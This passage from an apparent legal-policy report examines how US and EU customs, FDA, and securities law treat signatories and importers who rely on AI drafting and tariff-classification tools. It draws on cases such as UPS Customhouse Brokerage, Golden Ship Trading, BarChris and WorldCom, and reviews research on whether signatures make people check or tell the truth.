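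No customs statute or regulation defines reasonable care. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has a guide to it, dated September 2017, which predates every AI drafting tool in this comparison. Shapiro's *Customs Business Confusion* notes, citing the guide, that the duty includes seeking advice from experts such as lawyers, licensed brokers and customs consultants.

### The importer's duty and the importer's oath

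Congress created the duty of reasonable care in 1993, when it changed how customs officers and importers divide their work. CBP's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026) explains that the customs service no longer had to demand certain documents when goods arrived, and in exchange gained the power to demand them later. Importers now have to get the declaration right themselves and keep the evidence, normally for five years.

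Section 1484 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code requires the importer of record to use reasonable care when filing the value, classification and duty rate of goods. The importer of record is the owner or purchaser, or an appointed licensed customs broker. The section also requires the importer or an agent to certify each electronic filing as "true and correct to the best of his knowledge and belief". The filer therefore certifies only a belief, but the work behind the filing must meet the stricter standard of reasonable care.

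Section 1485 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code also requires a declaration under oath. An importer who bought the goods declares that the invoice prices are true and that all other statements in the entry and its documents are "true and correct", without limiting the declaration to the best of the importer's knowledge. That limit applies only to the value of goods that the importer didn't buy, such as free samples, perhaps because the importer has less reason to know what they are worth.

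An officer of the company can make this declaration. Anyone else needs specific authority and "knowledge of the facts". A clerk who forwards a model's output without knowing what is in the boxes might not qualify.

The importer also promises to hand over "at once" any information received that shows a statement to be wrong. This promise could matter a good deal for companies that use AI tools, because a review in June might show that the model had misclassified every shipment since February. The word "received" may not literally cover a company's own review, but the penalty rules give the company a strong reason to report what it finds.

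### A wrong code and $100,000 of lost duty

Section 1592 of Title 19 prohibits negligently, grossly negligently or fraudulently bringing goods into the United States by means of a material false statement or omission. Negligence means a failure to use reasonable care. Under CBP's guidelines, a person is grossly negligent if they knew or wantonly disregarded the relevant facts and were indifferent to their legal obligations. Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood.

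Suppose a company imports $2 million of kitchen appliances in a year and uses a model to classify them. The model assigns a code with a 3% duty, but the correct code has an 8% duty, so the company pays $60,000 instead of $160,000. The appliances' domestic value, the statute's term for what they would sell for in the United States, is $3 million.

| Level of fault | Maximum penalty | Maximum if the company discloses first | Who must prove it |
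|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 (twice the lost duty) | Interest on $100,000 | The government proves the material false statement; the company must then disprove negligence |
| Gross negligence | $400,000 (four times the lost duty) | Interest on $100,000 | The government |
| Fraud | $3 million (the domestic value) | $100,000 (the lost duty) | The government, by clear and convincing evidence |

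In all three cases, the company must also pay the $100,000 in unpaid duty. If it wasn't negligent, it owes no penalty, and CBP can collect the duty only if its assessment of the shipments isn't yet final.

To benefit from disclosing first, the company must explain the violation before CBP opens a formal investigation, or at least before the company knows of one. It must also pay the missing duty immediately or within 30 days of CBP calculating it. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, a negligent company that disclosed after a year would pay about $7,000 in interest instead of a penalty of up to $200,000. The company therefore has good reason to keep checking a model's codes after filing them, even if it did too little beforehand.

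Copying the model's tariff code without opening the tariff would most likely be negligence. If the company's broker had warned that the model confused two kinds of appliance, and the company kept filing the model's codes, CBP would have a good case for gross negligence.

Section 1592 exempts clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they form part of a pattern of negligent conduct. In 1993 Congress added that an electronic system's unintentional repetition of an initial clerical error doesn't amount to such a pattern. The 1993 provision could help a company whose software misread a 3 as an 8 on an invoice and repeated the mistake on 50 shipments. But it probably wouldn't help with the appliances, because CBP treats clerical errors as mistakes of arithmetic or transcription, and choosing a tariff code is a matter of interpretation.

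People who didn't make the declaration can also be liable. In *United States v. Trek Leather* (2014), the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held Harish Shadadpuri, the president of an importing company, personally liable for his part in bringing in undervalued suits. The declared prices left out the cost of fabric that the manufacturers had received separately. The penalty for gross negligence was about $534,000, four times the lost duty. A manager who set up a careless classification process might face a similar claim, although Shadadpuri handled the shipments much more directly than such a manager would.

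### Why a record of checking is valuable

In a negligence case, once the government proves that a statement was false and material, the importer must prove that negligence didn't cause it, so the importer loses if the evidence about care is evenly balanced. In a prosecution under section 1001, by contrast, the government has to prove what the signatory of Form 356h knew.

The appliance company would therefore need to show what it did before it filed. A useful record would include:

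- the product specification that the company gave the model;
- the codes that the company considered, and why it rejected the others;
- the name of the person who compared the chosen code with the tariff and its legal notes;
- any advice from a broker, a lawyer or CBP itself.

If an employee did all this but wrote nothing down, the company would have to rely on that person's memory, perhaps four years later. But a log showing that the model had marked the code as doubtful and nobody followed up could help the government prove gross negligence. A supplier's assurance may not be enough to show reasonable care, as the importer in *United States v. Golden Ship Trading* found.

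### The broker's duty to supervise

Many importers pay a customs broker to prepare and file their declarations. A broker, whether a person or a firm, needs a licence. The regulations in eCFR's *Customs Brokers* require an individual applicant to score at least 75% in a CBP examination, and a corporation to have at least one officer who is a licensed broker. The broker's employees don't need their own licences.

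Section 1641 of Title 19 requires brokers to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over their customs business. The regulations define this as the degree of supervision needed to ensure that the broker handles the business properly and that employees provide substantially the same quality of service as the broker must. CBP can fine a broker up to $30,000 for a violation, or move to suspend or revoke its licence.

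The duty resembles a chief executive's certification of controls more than a signature on a single document. CBP may consider 13 listed factors when it judges a broker's supervision, including:

- the training and instructions that employees receive;
- the volume and type of business;
- the reject rate, meaning how many filings CBP rejects relative to the total;
- how often a licensed broker audits employees' work;
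- whether there are enough licensed brokers for employees to consult.

None of the factors refers to software. A model isn't an employee, so a broker couldn't satisfy the training factor by showing that a supplier had trained its model on millions of declarations. But the list is open-ended, and CBP could ask how the broker tested the model and who reviews its codes. A broker whose staff approve 500 suggested codes a day should also expect questions about volume.

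The reject rate is easy to measure but misses some important errors. CBP's system can reject a code that doesn't exist, but may accept a real code for the wrong product. The rate can also exaggerate a single fault. CBP confirmed in *Modernization of the Customs Broker Regulations*, which accompanied its 2022 rule, that its system counts every filing with the same wrong information as a separate rejection. A model that repeated one mistake on 200 declarations would add 200 rejections to the broker's record.

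Brokers asked CBP to count only their own mistakes, not those of importers. CBP refused, partly because it can't tell from a filing who made the mistake. It added that a broker must verify what an importer provides, including whether the classification is correct. A broker who receives AI-generated codes from a client therefore can't pass them on without checking them.

### Sixty entries at UPS

The leading case on brokers' supervision concerned a software control that lapsed. Between January and May 2000, UPS Customhouse Brokerage, the delivery company's customs arm, filed 60 declarations at Louisville, Kentucky, under a code for computer parts containing a cathode ray tube, the bulky glass tube in older screens. The customs service said the parts contained no such tube.

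UPS had plenty of warning. In *United States v. UPS Customhouse Brokerage, Inc* (Carman, 2008), the trial judge found that customs officials had concluded that importers and brokers used this code wrongly 99% of the time. The officials thought this was partly because a broker could use it to get goods released without working out the right code. They told UPS in training material that the code was "usually never correct!!!" The code carried no duty, but the customs service also wanted accurate trade statistics.

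Training didn't stop the errors, so in May 1998 UPS deleted the code from its electronic copy of the tariff. Staff could then enter it only by hand, with a supervisor's approval. But the customs service issued a new electronic tariff about twice a year, and UPS had to delete the code again each time. It failed to do so in January 2000, and the code remained available until at least the end of May.

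UPS filed about 375,000 declarations at Louisville in those months, or 2,900 to 3,900 a day. The 60 disputed ones were about one in 6,000. No licensed broker could have read every declaration carefully, so UPS had to rely on training, sampling and the block in its software. A broker who puts a similar block on an AI tool would need to retest it after every update to the tariff or the model.

The customs service imposed penalties of $90,000. UPS paid the first $15,000 and contested the rest. The trial judge ruled for the government in 2008, but the government lost the case because of the regulation's wording. At the time, the regulation listed ten factors that the customs service "will consider" when judging a broker's supervision. In *United States v. UPS Customhouse Brokerage, Inc* (Archer, 2009), the appeals court agreed that UPS had used the wrong code but held that "will" made all ten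 factors mandatory. Because the customs service hadn't shown that it considered them all, the court set aside the finding of poor supervision.

The case returned to the trial judge, who entered judgment for UPS in January 2010 (Carman, 2010, *United States v. UPS Customhouse Brokerage, Inc*). The judge found no evidence that the official responsible for the penalties had considered the ten factors, and refused to let the government build its case after the trial. UPS won because the customs service hadn't followed its own regulation, so the result doesn't establish that UPS supervised its staff well.

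CBP changed the regulation in 2022 so that it "may consider" the factors "in its discretion", and expanded the list from ten to 13. Brokers objected that CBP could penalise one mistake and ignore a good training programme. CBP replied that it needed flexibility, that brokers could still raise other factors in their defence, and that the UPS decision applied only to the old wording. If the same facts arose today, CBP could concentrate on the repeated warnings and the lapsed block, and UPS could no longer use the argument that won its case.

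The change gives brokers more reason to document their supervision. ArentFox Schiff's *Customs' New Modernized Broker Regulations Change the Broker-Importer Dynamic* (2022) lists practices that CBP has said may demonstrate good supervision, such as an internal manual, continuing training, and documented audits and reviews.

### An AI tool without a licence

CBP also ruled on an AI classification tool in HQ H350722 (16 January 2026). A foreign company without a broker's licence ran an online platform that connected importers with licensed brokers. Importers could upload shipping documents and use two tools to help them prepare declarations. US law allows only licensed brokers to conduct "customs business" for others, which includes classifying goods and preparing documents for CBP.

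One tool suggested tariff codes based on a product's name, material and use. The first six digits of a code are largely the same worldwide. The United States adds two digits that determine the duty rate, and usually two more for statistics. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, CBP held that the tool could suggest codes of up to six digits as general information unconnected with an actual or intended shipment. The tool could not suggest eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had hired a broker through the platform, because it would then be directing how they and the broker prepared the declaration.

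*CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) explains that the tool may be permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from the broker services and includes a meaningful disclaimer. If the two codes for the kitchen appliances had the same first six digits, a tool could stay within these narrow limits without settling the choice that cost $100,000.

CBP was stricter about the other tool, which scanned shipping documents, picked out the details needed for a declaration and could enter them. The agency held that this was customs business and needed a licence, because selecting and entering the data counts as preparing a document, even if the importer never files it.

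The licensing rule determines who may prepare a declaration but doesn't set a standard for checking it. A licensed broker could use the same two tools without the rule requiring the broker to measure their error rates or check any codes against the tariff, though the duty of supervision might. An importer doesn't need a licence to handle its own goods, so its employees could use an in-house model without any customs expertise, subject to reasonable care. But the platform's tool would need a licence even if it were more accurate than most brokers.

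Licensing may still improve checking indirectly, because a broker has passed an examination and has a licence to lose. Licensing can also exclude the people who know the product best. Shapiro criticises a 2022 CBP ruling that a supplier couldn't lawfully give its customers the tariff codes for its own goods. Yet a company can give much the same help to another company in its corporate group without a licence, provided it doesn't prepare or file the documents. Shapiro argues that CBP should extend this exception to unrelated businesses. That would also make it easier to sell AI classification tools, so CBP would have to rely more on the importer's reasonable care.

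### Stricter enforcement since June 2026

On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14411, which directs CBP to tighten customs enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *Customs Crackdown* (2026) reports that the order requires the agency to rewrite its guidelines on reducing penalties. The new minimum would be 50% of the penalty CBP first assesses, and repeat offenders would get no reduction.

For a negligent violation that costs the government duty, CBP's earlier guidelines allowed it to reduce the penalty to half the lost duty, so the appliance company might have paid as little as $50,000. If CBP assessed the maximum of $200,000, the new floor would raise that minimum to $100,000. The floor would matter less for gross negligence, because the earlier guidelines already set a minimum of 2.5 times the lost duty, or $250,000, which is more than half of the $400,000 maximum.

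The rule on repeat offenders could be harsh for companies that use AI, depending on how CBP defines a repeat offender. A model can put the same wrong code on 40 declarations before anyone notices, and CBP could treat this as one violation or as many. Morgan Lewis also considers it unclear how the floor will affect companies that disclose their errors first. Section 1592 limits those companies' penalties, and an executive order can't repeal it, so CBP shouldn't be able to charge a negligent importer more than interest after a valid disclosure.

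CBP has begun to enforce stricter rules on importers' registration details. Every importer needs an importer of record number, which it gets by submitting Form 5106 with its name, address and contact details. Since 18 September 2026, CBP has said it will immediately void the number of any importer whose information is inaccurate or incomplete, according to Clark Hill's *CBP Announces Enhanced Importer of Record Verification Program* (2026). The importer then can't bring in goods until it gets the number back.

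Reasonable care doesn't protect an importer from losing its number, because CBP acts on the error regardless of its cause. An importer could lose its number because software entered the broker's telephone number instead of the importer's. CBP sends notice to the most recent email address the importer provided, so the importer may not receive it if that address is wrong.

The order also calls for much more disclosure about supply chains. In September CBP published an advance notice seeking comments before it proposes any rule. Importers might have to submit or keep the documents that foreign exporters gave their own customs authorities. CBP asks whether reasonable care is an appropriate standard for ensuring that these documents are accurate, and how it should handle documents that aren't in English. An importer might well use a model to translate a Vietnamese export declaration, and would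 then have to take reasonable care that the declaration was accurate without being able to check the translation against the original.

The order set a deadline of 180 days, or 30 November 2026, for most of its regulatory changes. The disclosure rules weren't ready by then. Comments were originally due on 1 December, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported on 30 November that importers would have longer to respond, so the disclosures are not yet legally required. CBP was already collecting more through audits before the order. In the 2025 financial year, it recovered about $235 million from 465 audits, nearly twice as much money as the year before.

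### Responsibility without a care standard in the European Union

Under Article 15 of the EU's Union Customs Code, a person who lodges a customs declaration is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of its information and for the authenticity, accuracy and validity of the supporting documents. The article does not limit this responsibility to errors the person knew about, and it makes no exception for someone who took reasonable care.

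An importer who submits a forged certificate of origin is therefore responsible for its authenticity, even if no one could have detected the forgery. The importer is also responsible for a wrong tariff code, whether it came from a model, a consultant or an employee. If a customs representative, the EU's equivalent of a broker, lodges the declaration, Article 15 makes the representative responsible too.

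Responsibility for the declaration isn't quite the same as owing the duty, which depends on how the representative acts:

- In direct representation, the representative acts in the importer's name. The importer is the declarant and normally owes the duty alone.
- In indirect representation, the representative acts in its own name on the importer's behalf. The representative is the declarant, both of them owe the duty, and customs can collect all of it from either.

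Suppose a model's wrong code costs the EU €100,000 in duty. A direct representative would normally owe none of it, but an indirect representative might have to pay all of it if the importer had gone out of business. Importers based outside the EU usually need indirect representation, so their representatives have a strong financial reason to check a model's codes.

A US broker faces this risk mainly when it acts as the importer of record. Even then, section 1485 lets it avoid liability for additional duties if it names the actual owner when the goods arrive and, within 90 days, produces the owner's promise to pay them.

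Under Article 77 of the Union Customs Code, someone who supplied false information for a declaration can owe the unpaid duty if they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it was false. This could apply to an exporter who gave the wrong country of origin. It is much less certain that it would apply to the vendor of an AI tool, who may never have seen the shipment and could argue that the customer chose the tariff code.

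Care can still affect the penalty. Article 42 lets each member state set its own penalties as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the same carelessly chosen code can lead to different fines in different member states. Care seldom cancels the duty owed. Customs can waive duty that it failed to charge because of its own error, if the importer acted in good faith and couldn't reasonably have detected the error, but a mistake by the importer's model doesn't count as an error by customs.

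An importer who is unsure of a tariff code can ask for a binding decision before the goods arrive. In the EU, the decision normally binds both customs and the importer for three years. In the United States, CBP issues binding rulings. A company with thousands of products couldn't sensibly request a decision for each, but it could get them for the products where a mistake would cost most, and then test whether its model gives the same codes.

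## When a signatory may rely on other people or on software

A finance chief depends on accountants in dozens of subsidiaries, and an importer depends on the factory that made the goods. Neither can check everything they sign for, so both sign partly in reliance on work done by someone or something else. If the law let signatories rely on anyone, a signature would show only that someone had handled the document, but nobody could honestly sign a long filing if the law allowed no reliance at all.

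No single test of reliance applies across these regimes, but their cases and regulations usually turn on some combination of four conditions:

- the source is competent to answer the question;
- the signatory has grounds for trusting the source, beyond the source's own word;
- there are no warning signs that the answer is wrong;
- someone has to answer for it if it is.

Suppose a drug company has to state that an ingredient contains no more than 0.1% of a toxic impurity. A colleague who tested the ingredient in the company's laboratory can meet all four conditions. Testing is the colleague's job, the signatory knows their work, the colleague can mention a doubtful result, and the company can dismiss them for inventing a result. But the grounds for relying on a colleague are often weaker than they seem. People tend to trust colleagues because they know them, and a signatory probably doesn't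 know how often a particular colleague gets a figure wrong.

An outside toxicologist has qualifications and a reputation to lose, and may be legally liable for bad advice. But experts answer the question the company asks, using the material it gives them. If the company gives the toxicologist a figure of 0.1% and the true figure is 0.4%, an opinion on whether 0.1% is safe is no help.

The supplier knows the ingredient best and is responsible for it under the sales contract. But it also wants to sell the ingredient, and the signatory may never see how the supplier tested it.

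A language model that reads the laboratory's results and writes the sentence may copy figures very accurately, but the signatory has grounds for believing this only if somebody has tested the model on similar documents. Warning signs are harder to notice, because a model can state a wrong figure as fluently as a right one. Nobody can dismiss, sue or prosecute the model. The employee who ran it can be held accountable for using it, and the vendor perhaps for a defective product, but neither has necessarily vouched for the figure.

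### Suppliers' certificates at Purolea

In its warning letter to Purolea, the FDA also objected to a form of reliance that did not involve AI. The company had accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis, in which suppliers report their own test results, without ever establishing whether those results were reliable. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of a type of contamination that has killed people in several countries.

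Section 211.84 of the manufacturing regulations allows a company to accept a supplier's certificate for an ingredient instead of running every test itself. The company must still run at least one test to confirm the ingredient's identity, and must validate the supplier's results at appropriate intervals.

A company could treat a drafting model in the same way. For each report, a reviewer would confirm that the model had used the right trial and the current tables, which corresponds to the identity test. From time to time, someone would trace every figure in a sample of reports back to its source and record how many were wrong. Like Purolea with its suppliers, a company that has never done this has no basis for assuming the output is correct, though it may be.

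The analogy is weaker on consistency. A supplier's laboratory usually repeats one test by one method, so its past accuracy is a fair guide to its next result. A model's accuracy can change with the wording of an instruction, the layout of a table or an update from the vendor, so checking it at an "appropriate interval" might mean checking it after every update.

A contract with the vendor wouldn't transfer the responsibility. The FDA told Purolea's owner that it regards contractors as "extensions of the manufacturer" and that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility.

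The FDA did not draw this analogy, and it set a stricter rule for AI agents than for suppliers. A manufacturer that has validated a supplier's test results can skip most of its own ingredient tests, but a person in Purolea's quality unit would have to review and clear any output from an agent, however well the company had tested the agent. The FDA didn't explain the difference, which may reflect Purolea's poor record, or that a supplier's certificate reports a measurement while the agents had written the rules that the factory was supposed to follow.

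### An exporter's word about T-shirts

Joanne Wu set up the Golden Ship Trading Company to import T-shirts from Hui Tse Nu, who told her he had a factory in the Dominican Republic. She hired a licensed customs broker, and Hui supplied the information for the import documents. Wu signed declarations for three shipments in 1992 and 1993 that gave the Dominican Republic as the country of origin. But the bodies of the shirts came from China. The Dominican factory only sewed on the sleeves, which wasn't enough to change the shirts' origin under the rules of the time.

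In *United States v. Golden Ship Trading Company*, Barzilay (2001) held that Wu had been negligent. Wu had testified that the documents gave the Dominican Republic as the origin, "so I just signed them". She had never asked where the fabric was from or where the broker got its information. The broker's information came from Hui, on whom Wu was already relying, so hiring the broker had not given her an independent source.

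Wu argued that Hui had deceived her, and that if it took a team of customs investigators to uncover the fraud, she could hardly have done so alone. Barzilay called this circular, because Wu had never tried. If she had asked about the shirts' origin, or at least looked into Hui's credentials and business, she could have argued that she took reasonable care, even if she had found nothing.

The government wanted $44,656 in penalties, and the court told the two sides to try to agree on an amount. The court refused to award another $14,568 in duties for false labelling, because Customs would have turned away correctly labelled shirts for lack of the proper visa, and no one would have owed those duties.

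An importer who copies a country of origin from a model's answer is in much the same position as Wu, and can't argue that the error was too well hidden to find without having looked for it. Wu could have made that argument after asking a few questions, though it might still have failed. The judgment doesn't establish how much checking is enough.

Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* (2026) advises importers to keep a record of the question they asked the AI tool, its answer, the sources they opened and the decision they reached. It warns that relying on an AI answer without checking it doesn't satisfy reasonable care. Thomson Reuters sells such tools, but this advice fits *Golden Ship* well. The paper goes too far in claiming that a customs ruling of January 2026 made a human in the loop a legal requirement, because that ruling concerned who needs a broker's licence.

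One of the company's tools has reportedly passed the US customs broker examination six times. That is some evidence of competence, but the pass mark is 75%, so a tool could pass with a quarter of its answers wrong. An importer of kitchen appliances would still need to know how often the tool misclassifies them.

### Expert and non-expert parts of a prospectus

US securities law has more detailed rules on reliance. A company that sells securities to the public normally files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and any experts whose reports the statement includes.

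The company has no defence based on care. The others do, but *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) explains that what they must prove depends on who stands behind the false passage:

- If an expert does, as with audited accounts, the other defendants must show that they didn't believe the passage was untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so.
- If no expert does, they must show that they carried out a reasonable investigation, and that it left them with reasonable ground to believe the passage was true.

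Reasonableness here means what a prudent person would do in managing their own property. An auditor's opinion gets the more lenient treatment only if it is a full audit opinion and appears in the registration statement with the auditor's consent. An expert who consents also becomes liable to investors for that part of the statement, which is why other people may check it less.

The leading case on the non-expert parts is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (McLean, 1968). BarChris built bowling alleys. It sold $3.5 million of bonds in May 1961 and defaulted on them that November. The prospectus claimed about $6.9 million in unfilled orders, which overstated them by at least $4.49 million (Black and Britton, 1970, *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*).

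The outside directors were entitled to rely on the audited figures, but not on management's assurances about the rest of the document. They had only recently joined the board, and when they asked the company's officers whether the document was accurate, the officers said it was. The judge held that a prudent person wouldn't act on an important matter solely on the word of near strangers. The treasurer blamed the lawyers and auditors, who could have found the facts in the company's books, but this defense failed because he knew the company's finances himself. The two founders said they had found the document hard to read, and the judge replied that a director who signs is liable whether or not he read it.

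The underwriters had left the investigation to their lawyers, who questioned management and accepted the answers without properly examining the company's minutes and contracts. The underwriters' belief that the managers were honest made no difference. Even the auditors failed on their follow-up review, because the employee who spent about 20 hours on it was "too easily satisfied with glib answers". Asking a model whether its own draft is accurate is open to the same criticism.

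*WorldCom* concerned warning signs. The telephone company's underwriters had sold $16.9 billion of its bonds in 2000 and 2001, relying on audits by Arthur Andersen. But line costs, WorldCom's largest operating cost, took up a much smaller share of revenue than at its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The underwriters pointed out that this difference was public and that nobody else had treated it as a sign of fraud. The court refused to rule in their favour before trial because a jury could find that the difference was a red flag, which would have obliged them to investigate the audited figures.

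The underwriters had only comfort letters for the unaudited quarterly figures. In a comfort letter, an auditor reports on a review more limited than an audit. The court called these letters "important evidence" but not enough on their own. It also held that an underwriter must investigate even if the investigation would have found nothing, and that an underwriter who investigates reasonably isn't liable for missing the fraud. The result in *Golden Ship* rests on much the same reasoning.

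The banks settled, so no jury decided whether the cost ratio was a red flag. According to *Breaking the Banks* (2005), fourteen of them had agreed to pay nearly $3 billion by the day before jury selection was due to start, and the whole WorldCom settlement came to $6.1 billion.

A language model can't be an expert under section 11, because it has no profession and can't consent to liability. A passage drafted by a model therefore belongs to the non-expert parts, and the signers, directors and underwriters must all have reasonably investigated it to have a defense. This can also apply to quarterly and annual reports, since established companies may incorporate them into a registration statement by reference. If a valuation firm used a model and consented to the inclusion of its report, the firm would be the expert and would answer for the model's mistakes.

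The red-flag test is also useful outside securities law. If a model attributes a furniture maker's lower margins to higher freight costs, but every competitor reported that freight got cheaper, the finance chief has a reason to check the ledger.

### Can a model give an assurance?

The FDA's animal drug certification lets a signatory rely on "assurances from qualified personnel" instead of reviewing the submission personally. One argument holds that a model's output can never be such an assurance, because a person who gives an assurance accepts the consequences of being wrong. A medical writer who tells the signatory that the figures are right may lose a job or face prosecution if the writer invented them. The writer therefore has a reason to check the figures and to admit not having checked. A model faces no such consequences, so on this view somebody still has to verify any statement it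 generates that the figures are correct.

The opposing argument is that accountability is a means to an end. Regulators want correct documents, and people already rely on instruments that can't be held accountable, such as laboratory thermometers, because they have been calibrated. Suppose a company tests a checking tool on old reports with known errors and finds that it misses 2 wrong figures in 100, while a tired colleague misses 15. In a draft with 20 wrong figures, the tool would miss 0.4 on average and the colleague 3. The colleague could be held accountable for the errors, but the filing would be less accurate.

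This reply depends heavily on the quality of the measurement. If a company checks 300 of a model's figures and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, but a study report with 2,000 figures could still contain nearly 20 mistakes. The calculation also holds only if the next report resembles the ones in the test and the vendor hasn't changed the model. An error rate for copied figures doesn't measure how often the model leaves out a side effect.

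The first argument is right about the word "assurance", and "personnel" plainly means people, but the argument doesn't rule out relying on a model. A qualified employee could test the tool, record its error rate and the documents that rate applies to, and tell the signatory that it is good enough for this submission. The assurance would then come from a person who is accountable for it and who based it on the test results. An employee who merely forwarded the model's draft with a note that it looked fine would have given an assurance with almost no basis.

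### How much reliance each regime allows

| Regime | What the signatory or responsible person vouches for | Standard of fault | Who is exposed | Reliance allowed | AI-specific text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug application (Form 356h) | Data "have been reviewed" and are true to the best of the signatory's knowledge | Knowing and wilful falsehood for a crime; none for refusing the application | Signatory and company | Not addressed | 2025 draft guidance, which excludes most drafting |
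| FDA manufacturing records | Quality unit has approved the document; a second person has checked the master record | No intent needed | Company, and senior officers under the Park doctrine | Suppliers' test results, once validated | Purolea letter: a person must clear any AI output |
| EU medicine dossier | Experts drew up and signed the summaries | None for suspension; intention or negligence for Commission fines | Mainly the company | Not addressed | 2024 reflection paper, covering AI drafting of product information only |
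| EU batch release | Batch complies with the law and the marketing authorisation | Depends on national law | Qualified Person | Audits, other Qualified Persons and the quality system, if well founded | Draft Annex 22 |
| SEC annual and quarterly reports | Report is true, based on the officer's knowledge; officers have evaluated the controls | Knowledge for a crime; none for recovering excess bonuses | Chief executive, finance chief and company | Sub-certification is usual but not required | Chief accountant's statement, not a rule |
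| US prospectus (section 11) | Contents are true and omit nothing material | Negligence, which defendants must disprove; none for the company | Company, signers, directors, underwriters and experts | Expert parts, unless there are warning signs | None in the statute |
| British senior managers | No set wording; the manager answers for an area of the business | Failure to take reasonable steps | The manager | Yes, if reasonable | None; the FCA relies on existing rules |
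| US customs | Entry is true to the best of the filer's knowledge; importer used reasonable care | Negligence, which the importer must disprove | Importer, and others who take part | Expert advice, but not unverified facts | January 2026 ruling on licensing |
| EU customs | Declaration is accurate and complete | None for responsibility; national law for penalties | Declarant, including some representatives | No defence to responsibility | None in the Union Customs Code |

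Signatories have the most room to rely on a validated tool in financial reporting. The officers must evaluate their controls, and a measured error rate is the kind of evidence they need to do so. The British test of reasonable steps could also allow such reliance if the manager had seen more than the supplier's own confirmation.

In US customs law, an importer could offer test results as evidence of reasonable care. But after *Golden Ship*, it would be risky to rely on a vendor's figures without asking how the vendor obtained them.

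The FDA's rules are mixed. Form 356h doesn't restrict who or what reviews the data, so it neither allows nor forbids reliance on a tool. In manufacturing, section 211.68 bases the amount of checking on a computer system's complexity and reliability, which is close to the argument for validated tools. The instruction to Purolea weighs against that argument, but the FDA addressed it to one company.

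The EU's draft Annex 22 would allow a signatory to rely on some software in critical work, but not on generative models. Under Article 12, an expert could use a well-tested tool to find copying errors in a clinical summary, but not to decide which findings mattered.

Under EU customs law, a declarant is equally responsible for an incorrect declaration whether they guessed the commodity code or used a model that is wrong once in 1,000 declarations.

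## Whether signatories check what they sign

No published study appears to measure how often signatories check AI-assisted filings before the filings go to the FDA, the EMA, a financial supervisor or a customs authority. The available evidence is indirect and comes from share prices, foreclosure cases, court briefs, experiments on honesty, and tests of people who review a machine's work.

The nearest study, *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025), examines AI drafts rather than the people who sign them. It tested a drafting tool on two applications to start human trials of a drug, both of which the drug company Takeda had written by hand and the FDA had cleared. The tool drafted the summaries of the laboratory and animal studies in 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 hours for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours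 by hand. An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts at about 70% and 78%, and a panel of experts analysed their faults in more detail.

The authors, who work for Takeda and the tool's vendor, report that the drafts contained no critical errors. They had defined critical errors in advance, giving as examples a wrongly attributed "no adverse effect" level (the highest dose that causes no harm) and the omission of a mandatory analysis of the doses given. Yet their results show that the tool assigned such levels to test-tube studies, where they don't belong, and left out the mandatory analysis every time. It also gave an onset time of 11 hours instead of 7. It's hard to see why none of these errors counted as critical.

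The drafts came from a 2024 model, so current tools may do better. But the study records only the errors that the writer and the panel found, and nobody had to sign anything. Checking the first application against all 18,870 pages of its sources would take about 314 hours of reading at a page a minute. A checker who looked up only the relevant pages would need far less time, but might not notice what the tool had left out.

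### Signing and honesty

For several years there seemed to be good evidence that signing a form before filling it in, rather than afterwards, could make people more truthful. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues reported three experiments in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end*. In one laboratory test, people could earn more by overstating how many puzzles they had solved. About 37% of those who signed a declaration of honesty before filling in the form cheated, compared with 79% of those who signed afterwards.

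The third experiment used forms on which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can mean a higher premium, so those who signed at the top appeared more honest. The idea was easy to adopt, and some government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

The finding did not replicate. In 2020 all five original authors and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five variations on the experiment with a total of 4,559 participants, and directly repeated a laboratory test with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of them.

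In August 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, but in this data every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no one had driven further. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in data from one of the laboratory tests.

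The failed replications show only that moving the signature line doesn't help; signatures in general may still affect honesty. The replications also have limited bearing on checking, because participants were reporting things they already knew, such as how many puzzles they had solved. An official who signs a drug application without noticing an invented study isn't lying, so a stronger wish to be honest would help only if it led the official to look the study up.

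### The first sworn certifications by US officers

In June 2002, a few weeks before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate or explain why they couldn't. Most had until 14 August. If investors had thought that the oath would make officers check their accounts, or would expose those who were afraid to sign, share prices should have moved.

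In *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) compared companies that certified on time with companies that didn't, and found no significant investor reaction to either group. Investors may have thought the signatures meaningless, or they may already have known which companies had doubtful accounts, in which case they would have learned nothing new even from an informative oath.

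*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006), a smaller study, points the other way. It examined 42 banking groups covered by the same order. Their shares rose by a small but statistically significant amount when they certified, and the gains were related to how hard a bank's business was for outsiders to assess. One would expect an officer's word to be most useful when a business is hard to assess, but the sample was small and covered one industry during a turbulent summer. Both studies measure what investors believed about the signatures, not whether any officer checked the accounts before signing.

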